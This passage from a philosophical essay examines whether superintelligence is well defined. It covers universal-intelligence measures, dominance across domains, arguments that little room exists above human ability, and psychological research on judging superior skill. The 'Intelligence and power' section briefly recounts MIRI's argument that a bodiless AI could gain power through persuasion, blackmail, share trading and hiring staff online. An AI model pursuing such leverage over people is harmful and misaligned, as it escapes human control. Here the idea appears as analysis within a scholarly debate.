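- K is the complexity of μ. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised general-purpose computer.
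- 2⁻ᴷ is the weight of μ. It halves with every extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. With these weights, Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. It scores lower than a crude learner that records which action has worked best after each observation and takes that action nine times out of ten. This is reasonable for a measure of generality. But Legg and Hutter also wonder whether humans would score very high compared with some learning algorithms,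 since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. A machine might therefore score higher than a person and still be much less useful.

The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, much as the length of a recipe depends on the language it is written in. Changing the machine alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million. Even small changes can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, trading and navigation, and their shortest programs are 10 and 12 bits long. Trading then counts four times as much as navigation. If navigation has a weight of 1, an agent that earns 0.9 at trading and 0.1 at navigation scores 3.7, while an agent with the opposite results scores 1.3. On a reference machine where the two program lengths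 are swapped, the agents' scores are swapped too.

Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference machine can change which agent comes out as more intelligent, though they expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be large. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same weights for environments as the test. When they put nearly all the test's weight on an environment where AIXI's first action permanently ends all reward and any other first action brings full reward, AIXI scored close to zero. With another choice of weights, an agent that always does nothing scores almost as high as any agent could. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

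Leike and Hutter designed these weightings to cause problems, and they call the reference machines behind them unnatural. Their results don't show that two sensible reference machines would disagree so badly. But attempts to define a "natural" reference machine have failed so far, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find K for every environment.

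Even a perfect score might not show how well a system would do in our own world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving system, designed for roads, would be much safer, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### Better at everything without a single scale

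Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that nobody has found weights that every reasonable person must accept. But we don't need weights to understand the claim that a machine is better than the best humans at everything. Kelly himself predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". This prediction could be true or false, so the claim it denies must be meaningful.

Suppose there are only three domains, and that the best human in each scores 100. The table compares these humans with two imaginary systems.

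| | Mathematics | Strategy | Persuasion | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lopsided system | 150 | 140 | 60 | 116.7 | 94 |
| Even system | 110 | 105 | 101 | 105.3 | 103.6 |

The lopsided system is well ahead of the humans when all the domains have equal weights, but it falls behind if persuasion counts three times as much as each of the others. If mathematics and strategy have equal weights, the system stays ahead until persuasion makes up about 53% of the total. Many people would therefore agree that it is ahead despite using different weights. But someone who gives persuasion a larger share than that hasn't made a mistake, and no further test of the system could show that they had.

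The even system wins with any weights, because its lowest score is 101 and a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score in it. Being better than the comparison on every item is called dominance, and no weighting can reverse the resulting ranking.

Dominance also avoids a problem with averaging scores, which is that the ranking can depend on the unit of measurement. If the scores represent tasks completed per hour, the lopsided system averages 116.7 against the humans' 100, so it looks faster. But if both sides do 100 tasks in each domain, one after another, the humans take three hours and the lopsided system takes about three minutes longer, because it spends so much time on persuasion. The ranking changes because we measured hours per task instead of tasks per hour, while the system's abilities and the importance of each domain stayed the same. The even system wins on both measures,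 finishing about nine minutes before the humans.

Researchers who score real systems have met the same difficulty. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that plain averages hide weaknesses and so inflate the scores of leading models. It replaces them with a range of averages, from lenient to strict, but still concludes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues that grades how well a system performs separately from how general it is. A system that earned the scheme's highest performance grade, "outperforms 100% of humans", on every task would dominate humans.

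A strange intelligence could also exceed us in every domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that people will probably keep some strengths as long as our brains and AI systems have different architectures. They have good reason to expect uneven abilities, but uneven abilities can all be above human level. Scores of 150, 140 and 101, for example, are all higher than a human score of 100. Actual systems had not reached that level when *A Definition of AGI* (2025) found them "jagged", with profound weaknesses in some areas, including memory. Whether engineers can raise the lowest scores above ours depends on how the technology develops, not on the concept of intelligence.

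Kelly thinks no single system can excel at every kind of thinking, because every design involves trade-offs. He compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many things but none of them very well. Machines as a group can run faster, lift more and cut better than people, but he points out that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. His argument shows at most that a general system will lose to specialised machines, whereas a superintelligence only has to beat people. It could also use specialised programs itself. For example, a system that passes its chess positions to a chess program will play as well as that program.

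Pinker compares "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can define Superman's abilities and would recognise him on sight, but no single phenomenon explains flight, X-ray vision and great strength, so we will almost certainly never meet him. Aaronson replies that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have mocked the computer in the same way, asking why one device would let people talk to friends, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. The sceptic would have been right that the device was hard to build but wrong that the idea made no sense. Aaronson's example shows that one mechanism can sometimes support many unrelated abilities, but not that intelligence is such a case. Pinker can also point to nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which people confidently predicted but nobody sells.

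### Which domains, and how far ahead

One agent can dominate another only across a limited list of domains. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently at some point, we can describe an environment that runs normally until then, and afterward rewards one of them forever and gives the other nothing. Even a superintelligence would lose to a beginner at a game that rewarded only the beginner's mistakes.

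Bostrom's definition avoids this by using the phrase "domains of interest", but it doesn't list them. *A Definition of AGI* uses ten domains inspired by a psychological theory of human abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call such a list anthropocentric, and it would be a poor way to compare an octopus with a squirrel. It works better here because the claim is about surpassing people at what people do.

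The result also depends on how finely we divide the domains. A system that scores 110 in mathematics might score 130 in algebra and 90 in geometry. It is ahead of the best humans if we count mathematics as one domain, but behind them in one of two domains if we split it. If the list is fine enough, a person will probably still be better at some odd task, such as guessing what an old friend is about to say. This is presumably why most definitions use phrases like "virtually all" or "practically every" domain. But once we allow exceptions, we have to decide which ones matter. Losing to people at card tricks is plainly less serious than losing to them at long-term planning, and that judgment gives the two domains different weights. The objection still applies here, and it will matter most if machines become better than people at nearly everything but not everything.

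The view also applies when people ask how far ahead a system is. The even system dominates the best humans, but a lead of one point in persuasion is hardly "far beyond" them. To judge a margin, we need a measure within each domain, and some domains have better measures than others. Chess players can compare strength by counting wins, but negotiating skill has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what twice the skill of the best negotiator would be. We also can't add the margins together, so phrases such as "a thousand times smarter than Einstein" have no definite meaning, and a person who can't picture what they describe hasn't misunderstood them.

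## The view that little room is left above humans

Some sceptics believe, roughly, that the best humans are already close to the limit of what any mind can do. If so, a machine could beat the best humans at everything and still not be far beyond them.

People often confuse two reasons for doubting that much room is left above humans. Some sceptics think people can already learn anything that any mind could learn, so a machine might think faster than we do but could not have ideas we couldn't understand. Others think a much more intelligent machine would achieve less than people imagine, because chance limits prediction, experiments take time and power depends on resources. Neither claim implies the other. People might be able to understand every idea in physics and still lose a war to a faster thinker. A machine might also have ideas no person could follow and still be unable to forecast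 an election.

### Whether people can understand anything a machine can

The claim about understanding draws on the theory of computing. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that one simple machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, can compute anything that any other machine of its kind can, given the right program. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite. A new computer is faster than an old one, but it can't compute anything the old one couldn't with enough time and memory.

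Supporters think human minds have crossed a similar threshold for learning. An ant's nervous system may be complex enough to work as a universal computer in principle, but nobody can teach an ant to run programs. People can learn to run them with pencil and paper, and they came up with the idea themselves. Some ideas are too big to hold in the mind at once, but people can work through them with the help of notes, software and colleagues. Supporters infer that if nobody could grasp an idea even with such help, no machine could grasp it either. The physicist David Deutsch defends a broad version of this claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can explain. If he is right, Bostrom's comparison with apes is misleading, because a machine could teach us whatever it knew, whereas nobody can teach physics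 to a chimpanzee.

Turing proved his result for computation, and nobody has proved anything like it for understanding. The claim also depends heavily on the words "in principle", because some arguments could take longer to follow than anyone lives. If a machine thought a million times as fast as a person, one hour of its reasoning would take a person a million hours, or 500 years at 2,000 working hours a year. A university could hand the work down through the generations, but then no single member would follow the whole argument.

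Defenders can answer that learning an idea is much quicker than discovering it. Einstein took about eight years to work out general relativity, and a good student can learn it in a year. This argument works for any idea that someone can condense into a lecture course, but it may not be possible to condense every idea that far. Programs can now predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, which no person can do unaided, and the biologists who use the predictions don't follow the calculations behind them.

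Differences between people raise another difficulty for the claim that human minds are universal. Suppose we ask whether someone with an IQ of 130, given a laptop and eternal youth, could come to understand quantum mechanics, then ask the same about someone with an IQ of 120, and so on down to 70. If universality is all or nothing, either the answer is yes for everyone or it changes to no between two people who barely differ. If it comes in degrees, a machine may have more of it than any person has. Deutsch's supporters can answer yes for everyone and add that some people would need longer, but nobody can run the experiment. Our inability to name an idea beyond human reach is weak evidence that there are none, since we wouldn't expect to be able to name one anyway, just as someone whose numerals could express every whole number might think them complete until asked to write a half.

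Even if the claim is true, it leaves a great deal of room for a machine to outdo us. A medieval lord could have understood gunpowder after a short explanation, but understanding it would not have protected his walls from an enemy who already had cannon. Similarly, a machine might produce ideas that we could learn one at a time, but in every field at once and faster than anyone could study them.

### How far chance limits prediction

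The best-known case that greater intelligence would achieve less than people imagine is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also reject a single scale of intelligence, but their argument here doesn't depend on it. They expect relatively few real-world tasks to be like chess, where machines far outperform people, because most work doesn't reward fast calculation. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the rest. In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor think the best people are already close to the "irreducible error", the error that remains however good the forecaster is, because events are partly random.

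Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and no information could improve on that figure. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is:

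p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the event, and (q − p)² comes from the forecaster's mistake. A person who says 60% when the true probability is 70% has an expected score of 0.22. A superintelligence can't do better than 0.21, so it can improve on the person's score by at most 0.01 on this question.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that no further information could help. A 70% forecast usually reflects both real chance and what the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose a better-informed forecaster could divide a large set of such events into two thirds that are 95% likely and one third that are 20% likely. The average chance is still 70%, but the expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.085. People who have only seen the undivided set could easily mistake 0.21 for the best possible score.

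Chaos also limits prediction. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every two days, measuring the system a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Planning can face a similar limit. If every step of a plan offers ten options, a machine that is a million times faster can search only six steps further ahead. Cleverness can help more than speed. A planner that can examine a trillion possibilities will see 12 steps ahead if it considers all ten options at each step, but about 25 if it can tell at a glance which three are worth considering. A clever planner may also avoid the need to predict, just as a person who can't forecast where a falling leaf will land can still pick it up and put it where they want it.

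How much room is left in practice is an empirical question, which Scott Alexander examines for forecasting in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He discusses a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, which found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, for example by capping salaries so that teams are evenly matched. In sports, smart forecasters beat a guess of 50% on every question by 0.04 Brier points. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most of the questions in his comparison concern geopolitics, professionals beat the same guess by 0.13 points. A limit on forecasting that looked plausible for sports would therefore have been far too low for world events.

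Alexander then estimates how much better the best possible AI might be. He imagines a market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen. AI would forecast 54% if it improved on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, and 56% if it improved on them by as much as an elite forecasting team improved on ordinary superforecasters. A third estimate, based on the size of the gap in chess, is 62%. These figures are extrapolated from earlier improvements, using some conversions that Alexander admits are rough, so they don't establish the true limit. Alexander himself puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the top human forecasters at about 70%.

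Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark by July 2026. Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters made their forecasts two years earlier, on completely different questions. He writes for Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, but he is right about this weakness. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new round.

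A direct contest on Metaculus avoids this problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a lead that chance could easily explain. The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In the separate, seasonal Metaculus Cup, an AI won for the first time on 5 September 2026 and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete with them.

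These results don't yet show which side is right. If people are near the limit, the bots should level off at about their current level; otherwise, they should keep improving. The gap barely changed between spring and summer, but one season is too short to establish a plateau.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They stress self-interest because many experiments ask people only to change an opinion or give up a small bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Their prediction is narrow enough that a machine could be far better than any person at winning votes, sales or donations without disproving it. *AI is not normal technology* disputes both of their predictions.

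A limit in forecasting or persuasion is also no evidence of a limit in most other domains. Chance affects who wins an election but not whether a proof is valid, and a chip designer doesn't need to predict next year's news. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to find a separate limit for each domain, or show that the domains without one don't matter much.

### Why small advantages can still matter

A machine that is only slightly better than people in some field may still have a large advantage over a long piece of work. Suppose a project has a hundred steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. A team of people that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A machine that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed about 90% of the time, even though the difference on a single step is less than one percentage point. With a thousand steps,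 the machine would succeed about 37% of the time and the team about once in 23,000 attempts.

The calculation assumes that nobody catches mistakes, but people use editors, auditors and inspectors to catch them. If checkers catch nine mistakes in ten, the team's reliability rises to 99.9% a step, which matches the unchecked machine. The same checking would raise the machine's reliability to 99.99%. On a hundred-step project, the team would then succeed 90% of the time and the machine 99%, so checking can remove most of the machine's advantage on short projects. On a thousand-step project the gap widens again, with the team succeeding 37% of the time and the machine 90%.

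Gains in different skills can also multiply one another. Astral Codex Ten argues that an AI a few percentage points better at forecasting known questions would probably also be better at noticing questions nobody had thought to ask, such as whether a new virus might spread, and at designing a policy in response. Measuring only its forecasts would miss most of the benefit.

### Waiting for experiments

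Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument about the speed of learning. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human within hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data and the data improved the cars, but they needed more than two decades because they couldn't let bad cars crash in large numbers. Much scientific and social knowledge requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to refuse to let AI companies rapidly run many more of them.

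Suppose a research project takes ten years, four spent thinking and six waiting for experiments. Bostrom's fast emulation would finish the thinking in an afternoon, but the project would still take six years, making it only 1.7 times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that. A better thinker could still save time by needing fewer experiments. If the six years consisted of six one-year experiments in succession, and the machine could choose the two that mattered, the project would take two years.

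The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar point in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). Children take years to become intelligent, and he doubts that an AI could grow up much faster, since it would have to learn from people and events that move at human speed. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers with the example of an old doctor who has seen twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years. That makes 100,000 visits, roughly the number of people who deal with Britain's National Health Service every 3.6 hours. A machine that learned from a year of the service's records would gain the equivalent of about fifty thousand years of experience.

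MIRI's example works for experience that already exists. Forecasting companies do something similar when they give a bot only the information available before some past event, compare its forecast with what happened, and try again with different instructions. A human forecaster can't forget the outcome and repeat the exercise. But existing records can't be used to learn the effects of a drug that nobody has taken. Finding out what it does after five years takes five years, unless the machine can simulate the human body well enough to replace the trial.

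### Intelligence and power

Cegłowski also doubts that intelligence gives as much control over others as people suppose. He doesn't claim that humans are near the top. When he sets out the argument he means to attack, he says nobody knows whether the smartest possible mind would be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. He argues that Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier, however much he knew about cats. Einstein could have tried force, but his intelligence would have added little. In the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns and failed to defeat them.

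MIRI replies that people are much easier to influence than cats. They respond to arguments, wages and blackmail, all of which can arrive as text, and a machine without a body could trade shares or hire staff over the internet. On the emu example, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the side that learns, as people did when they moved from fighting rats with clubs to using traps, poison and birth control. This answers the cat example well but the emu example only partly, because rats are still plentiful even though people are far more intelligent and have fought them for thousands of years.

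Cegłowski's best example is that Intel's greatest chip designers, if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip, because their ability depends on everyone else's tools and knowledge. MIRI answers that a rack of servers could hold whole villages of Einsteins, who could copy new skills to one another and start with everything humanity has written down. That would supply the missing colleagues but not the factories. A machine could pay people to run factories for it, though it would then depend on the human economy, at least at first.

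Narayanan and Kapoor generalise the point: they think we should ask about power, the ability to change one's environment. They note that modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because of knowledge and technology, which now include AI. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

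This comparison is with people who use AI, whereas most definitions of superintelligence compare the machine with people who don't. A machine could surpass every unaided person and still add to people's power instead of replacing it. Whether it did would depend on what the people contributed. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a person working with a program can hardly do better than accept the program's moves. If the same became true of medicine or military planning, people with AI would only be approving decisions they couldn't improve.

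### A disagreement about the world

Narayanan and Kapoor understand the claim they reject. They can say at which tasks they expect AI not to surpass humans and why, and they have made predictions that could prove wrong. A more vivid description of superintelligence would give them no reason to change their minds, but a bot that kept beating teams of superforecasters by a wide margin would. Their view explains less well why other people find superintelligence hard to picture, since most of them have probably never thought about irreducible error or the length of drug trials.

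Each side can suspect the other of missing the obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction AI is heading from claims about its speed and scale. A sceptic can accept that machines will keep getting better at more tasks and still doubt that they will soon be far better than humans at nearly all of them.

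Much of the remaining dispute is about machines that improve themselves. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives this as its main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would make today's estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that such a change could make his framework wrong, but denies that any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

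Self-improvement would not remove every limit. A machine that had redesigned itself a thousand times would still average a Brier score of 0.21 when forecasting events with a true 70% chance, and it could not make patients in a trial age faster. The AI Futures Project's argument also depends on enough important work being free of such limits, or on a good enough mind being able to find a way round them.

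## The view that ordinary limits of judgement get in the way

People who struggle to picture a superintelligence may simply be judging machines with the habits they use for everything else. Most of them have no theory about scales of intelligence or the limits of forecasting. Psychologists and economists have studied three habits that could cause this difficulty. People notice inferior skill more easily than superior skill. They guess what a machine can do from a few of its answers, as if it were a person. And they tend to treat what they can't imagine as impossible. People also misjudge exponential growth, but that affects when they expect such a machine more than what they think it would be like.

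None of the experiments used a machine that is better than people in every domain, because no such machine exists. The subjects judged other students, language models or strange events, so applying the results to superintelligence requires an inference.

### Recognising superior skill

The psychologist David Dunning (2011) argues in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* that in many areas of life, judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Marking a grammar test, for example, requires knowing grammar. People who lack the knowledge make mistakes, don't notice them, and don't notice when somebody else has chosen better. The Dunning–Kruger effect, which he described with Justin Kruger, is about self-assessment, particularly by poor performers who think they have done well. For superintelligence, it matters more whether people can see that someone else is better.

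Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 Cornell University students a grammar test of 20 questions. Some weeks later they invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter. Each received five other students' tests and estimated how many answers were right on each. On average, the strong students' estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the real scores and the weak students' estimates 0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match. The weak students were wrong by about 3.5 questions per test and the strong ones by about 1.8.

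Everyone then looked at their own test again. The strong students raised their estimates of their rank, because they had assumed their classmates knew as much as they did and now saw that this was wrong. The weak students didn't lower their estimates, even though they had just read several tests better than their own.

With a superintelligence, everybody would be in the position of the weak students. Dunning and his colleague Jeremy Cone studied a situation closer to this in work they called the "Cassandra quandary", after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. In an interview, SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, Dunning describes experiments in which people took a test of logical reasoning and then estimated how many questions other students had answered correctly. Nearly everyone could tell when a student had got only four out of 20. But they thought a student with a perfect score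 had got only 12 or 13, and an offer of up to $50 for accurate estimates made no difference.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a judge gets 13 of the 20 questions right and marks other tests by comparing them with his own answers. A perfect test matches his on the 13 questions he got right, so he gives it 13. Now suppose another student got four questions right, at random. On average, the judge also got 2.6 of those right. Both will be wrong on another 5.6 questions, and if each question has four equally tempting wrong options, they will choose the same one about 1.4 times. The judge therefore gives this student 4 on average, which is the correct score. The assumption of 13 is realistic, since the average score on one of Kruger and Dunning's tests of logical reasoning was 12.9 out of 20, although the later experiments may have used a different test.

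A judge who grades other people's answers against his own gives the highest mark to someone who shares all his answers, including the wrong ones. He can never find anyone better than himself, because when a more capable person gets a question right that he got wrong, he counts it as a mistake. If a machine could answer questions that no human can, every human judge using this method would mark those answers wrong. This would explain how people can hear that a system is far beyond them and still picture someone about as clever as the cleverest people they know.

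The evidence for the Cassandra quandary is thin. Dunning and Cone seem never to have published it as a journal article, and Dunning's academic CV, *Vita* (2025), lists no paper with that name and none written with Cone. *On Identifying Human Capital* (Dunning, 2015) reviews related research and concludes that most people fail to recognise genius in others, but it mostly covers his own work. The finding may also partly reflect a ceiling effect. Nobody can overestimate a perfect score, so any uncertainty among the judges will pull its average estimate down. By the same reasoning, judges should overestimate very low scores, but Dunning reports that they got those right. The ceiling effect therefore can't easily explain the whole pattern, though its contribution can't be measured without published data.

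### The statistical criticism

The better-known research on self-assessment has attracted much criticism. Fortune (2023) points out that people in the bottom quarter of a class do better, on average, than only 12.5% of their classmates. Suppose that everyone in the class guesses that they did better than 62%, whatever they know. The bottom quarter will then be 49.5 points too high on average, and the top quarter, whose true average is 87.5%, will be 25.5 points too low. A graph of these results would show the famous pattern even though the weak students had no special difficulty judging themselves. The guesses in Kruger and Dunning's test of logical reasoning were nearly this uniform. The bottom quarter placed their performance at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter at the 68th, but their actual percentiles were the 12th and the 86th.

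Other critics add that the pattern depends on how hard the task seems. Burson, Larrick and Klayman found in 2006 that people rate themselves low on tasks that feel difficult. On those tasks, weak performers judge themselves roughly correctly and strong performers make the largest errors.

Dunning has answered some of these criticisms. Test scores depend partly on luck, which weakens the link between what people think they scored and what they know. When he and his colleagues corrected for this, the overestimates hardly changed. He told Powell, in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Shows that People Don't Know What They Don't Know*, that the critics concentrate on the first two studies in the 1999 paper and ignore 25 years of later research. A recent study used chess players, who know their own ratings and what the ratings mean. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the researchers registered their analysis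 methods in advance to answer earlier complaints. In a talk published in Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, Dunning reports that players still thought on average that their ratings understated their strength, by up to 180 points. A player who really was 180 points stronger than an opponent would expect to score about 74% against them, counting a draw as half a win.

Some newer evidence favours the critics. An article by the John Templeton Foundation describes experiments in which Yuhan Han and Dunning tested experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident, but this could be because they got more answers right, not because they were better at telling which of their answers were right.

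Most of the criticism doesn't affect the grammar experiment. The students graded other people's tests, so researchers could compare those grades with the real scores without asking the students to rank themselves. But the experiment was small, with 36 students and one test, and the difference in correlations only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Not seeing how much better a task could be done

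People also have little idea of what they have missed. In an experiment that Dunning ran with Deanna Caputo and describes in his 2011 chapter, people played three rounds of Boggle, looking for words in a square of 16 letters, and then rated how well they had done. Some puzzles contained many more words than others. The ratings took account of the words that the players had found but not the ones they had missed. When the researchers told them how many they had missed, they readily took that into account.

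Caputo and Dunning planted different numbers of flaws in the methods of four studies and asked graduate students in psychology to criticise those methods. The students' ratings of their own work did not reflect how many flaws they had missed.

These experiments may bear on superintelligence more directly than the grading experiments, because they concern how much better a person could have done. A manager who has made the best plan she can think of doesn't know what better plans she missed. If she tries to imagine a machine that is far better at planning, she may well imagine one that produces her own plan faster and without minor errors. But the words that Boggle players underestimate having missed do exist, and anyone can count them afterwards. The experiment offers no evidence that much better plans exist in management, and sceptics who think humans can't be greatly surpassed would say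 that in many fields such plans don't exist.

People overrate themselves at some things and not others. Hardly anyone thinks they could perform heart surgery, but many football fans think they could manage their team better than its manager. Dunning's explanation is that people claim expertise only when they know enough scraps to put together an answer that sounds reasonable. If he is right, most people should readily accept that a machine could far surpass them at designing rocket engines. They should find it harder to imagine one that far surpasses them at raising children, running a meeting or cheering up a friend, because they do these things every day and think they know what doing them well looks like.

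The difficulty of judging ability beyond one's own usually makes people expect too little of such a system. It can also make them overrate it, since someone who can't check a proof may be as impressed by a wrong one as by a correct one. Visible results can correct both errors. For example, a beginner who understands none of a chess program's moves can still see that it wins.

### Guessing what a machine can do from a few answers

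Nobody can test a machine on every task, so people try it on a few and guess the rest. Someone who sees a language model answer a university physics question will probably expect it to do primary school arithmetic, but will draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this way of guessing the "human generalization function". They measured it in an online survey. Each person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

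For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find the pairs where people did, and asked mostly about those. They then used BERT's predictions in place of human judgements. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. In one example, people would become only slightly more confident that a model could answer a hard chemistry question after it got a basic question about colour right, but would probably change their minds about the chemistry if it got the colour question wrong.

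Both results could make a broadly superior system hard to picture. If people generalise only between tasks that look alike, seeing a machine prove a hundred theorems might not persuade them that it was also a good negotiator. They would have to see it succeed in many fields, and few people follow more than one or two closely. A silly mistake, by contrast, makes them expect less of the machine even on much harder tasks.

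Vafa and colleagues also found errors in the other direction. They tested eight models on the benchmark questions and scored how well people's expectations would match the results. If *b* is the probability that people give to a correct answer, and *y* is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The number α sets how much it matters to be wary of wrong answers. If people think a model has an 80% chance of being right, they earn 0.8 when it is right and 0.2 × α when it is wrong. An α of 1 suits someone who will use the model whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong. An α of 99 suits someone who needs to be 99% sure, perhaps for medical advice. The researchers then rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1.

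With equal weights, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored lowest, at 0.466. When the user needed to be 99% sure, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.392 compared with 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, because people who see a few good answers trust the model on questions it will get wrong.

The reversal appears in their data, but it is tiny. With an α of 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions that the model got wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 therefore mean that people would have given each model a slightly more than 60% chance of being right on the questions it failed, overestimating both by almost the same amount. The result also depends on BERT's imitation of human judgement and on a sample of 500 pairs of questions.

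A more capable machine can give its users worse results. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who works out that the first model can only do arithmetic will use it only for that and always get correct answers. The same user may decide that the second model is good at mathematics in general and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. A third of the answers will then be wrong. The researchers prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one can do everything the other can and more, provided that neither gets everything right or everything wrong.

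### Judging machines by human difficulty

People seem to guess what an AI can do by treating it as a person. Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux studied this in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), using standardised mathematics questions. A student who solves a hard problem can nearly always solve an easy one, and a student who fails an easy problem will rarely solve a hard one. Subjects expected the same of AI, but its results were unrelated to how hard people found the questions.

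The ladder of difficulty can mislead people in either direction. They expect too much of an AI when they see it solve a hard problem and assume it can solve all the easier ones, and too little when they see it fail an easy problem and write it off for harder ones. Both guesses go wrong for what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. Two people could form opposite opinions of the same model because one saw its proof and the other saw it miscount some letters.

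The ladder would be less misleading about an actual superintelligence, because if a system were better than the best humans at practically everything, people could safely conclude from its success on hard problems that it could do easy ones too. But the ladder comes from experience with people, so it stops at the best person. Someone who sees a machine do the work of a leading physicist will probably place it level with a leading physicist. That would help explain why many people imagine a superintelligence as a very well-read professor, though Dreyfuss and Raux didn't test how people picture machines above human level.

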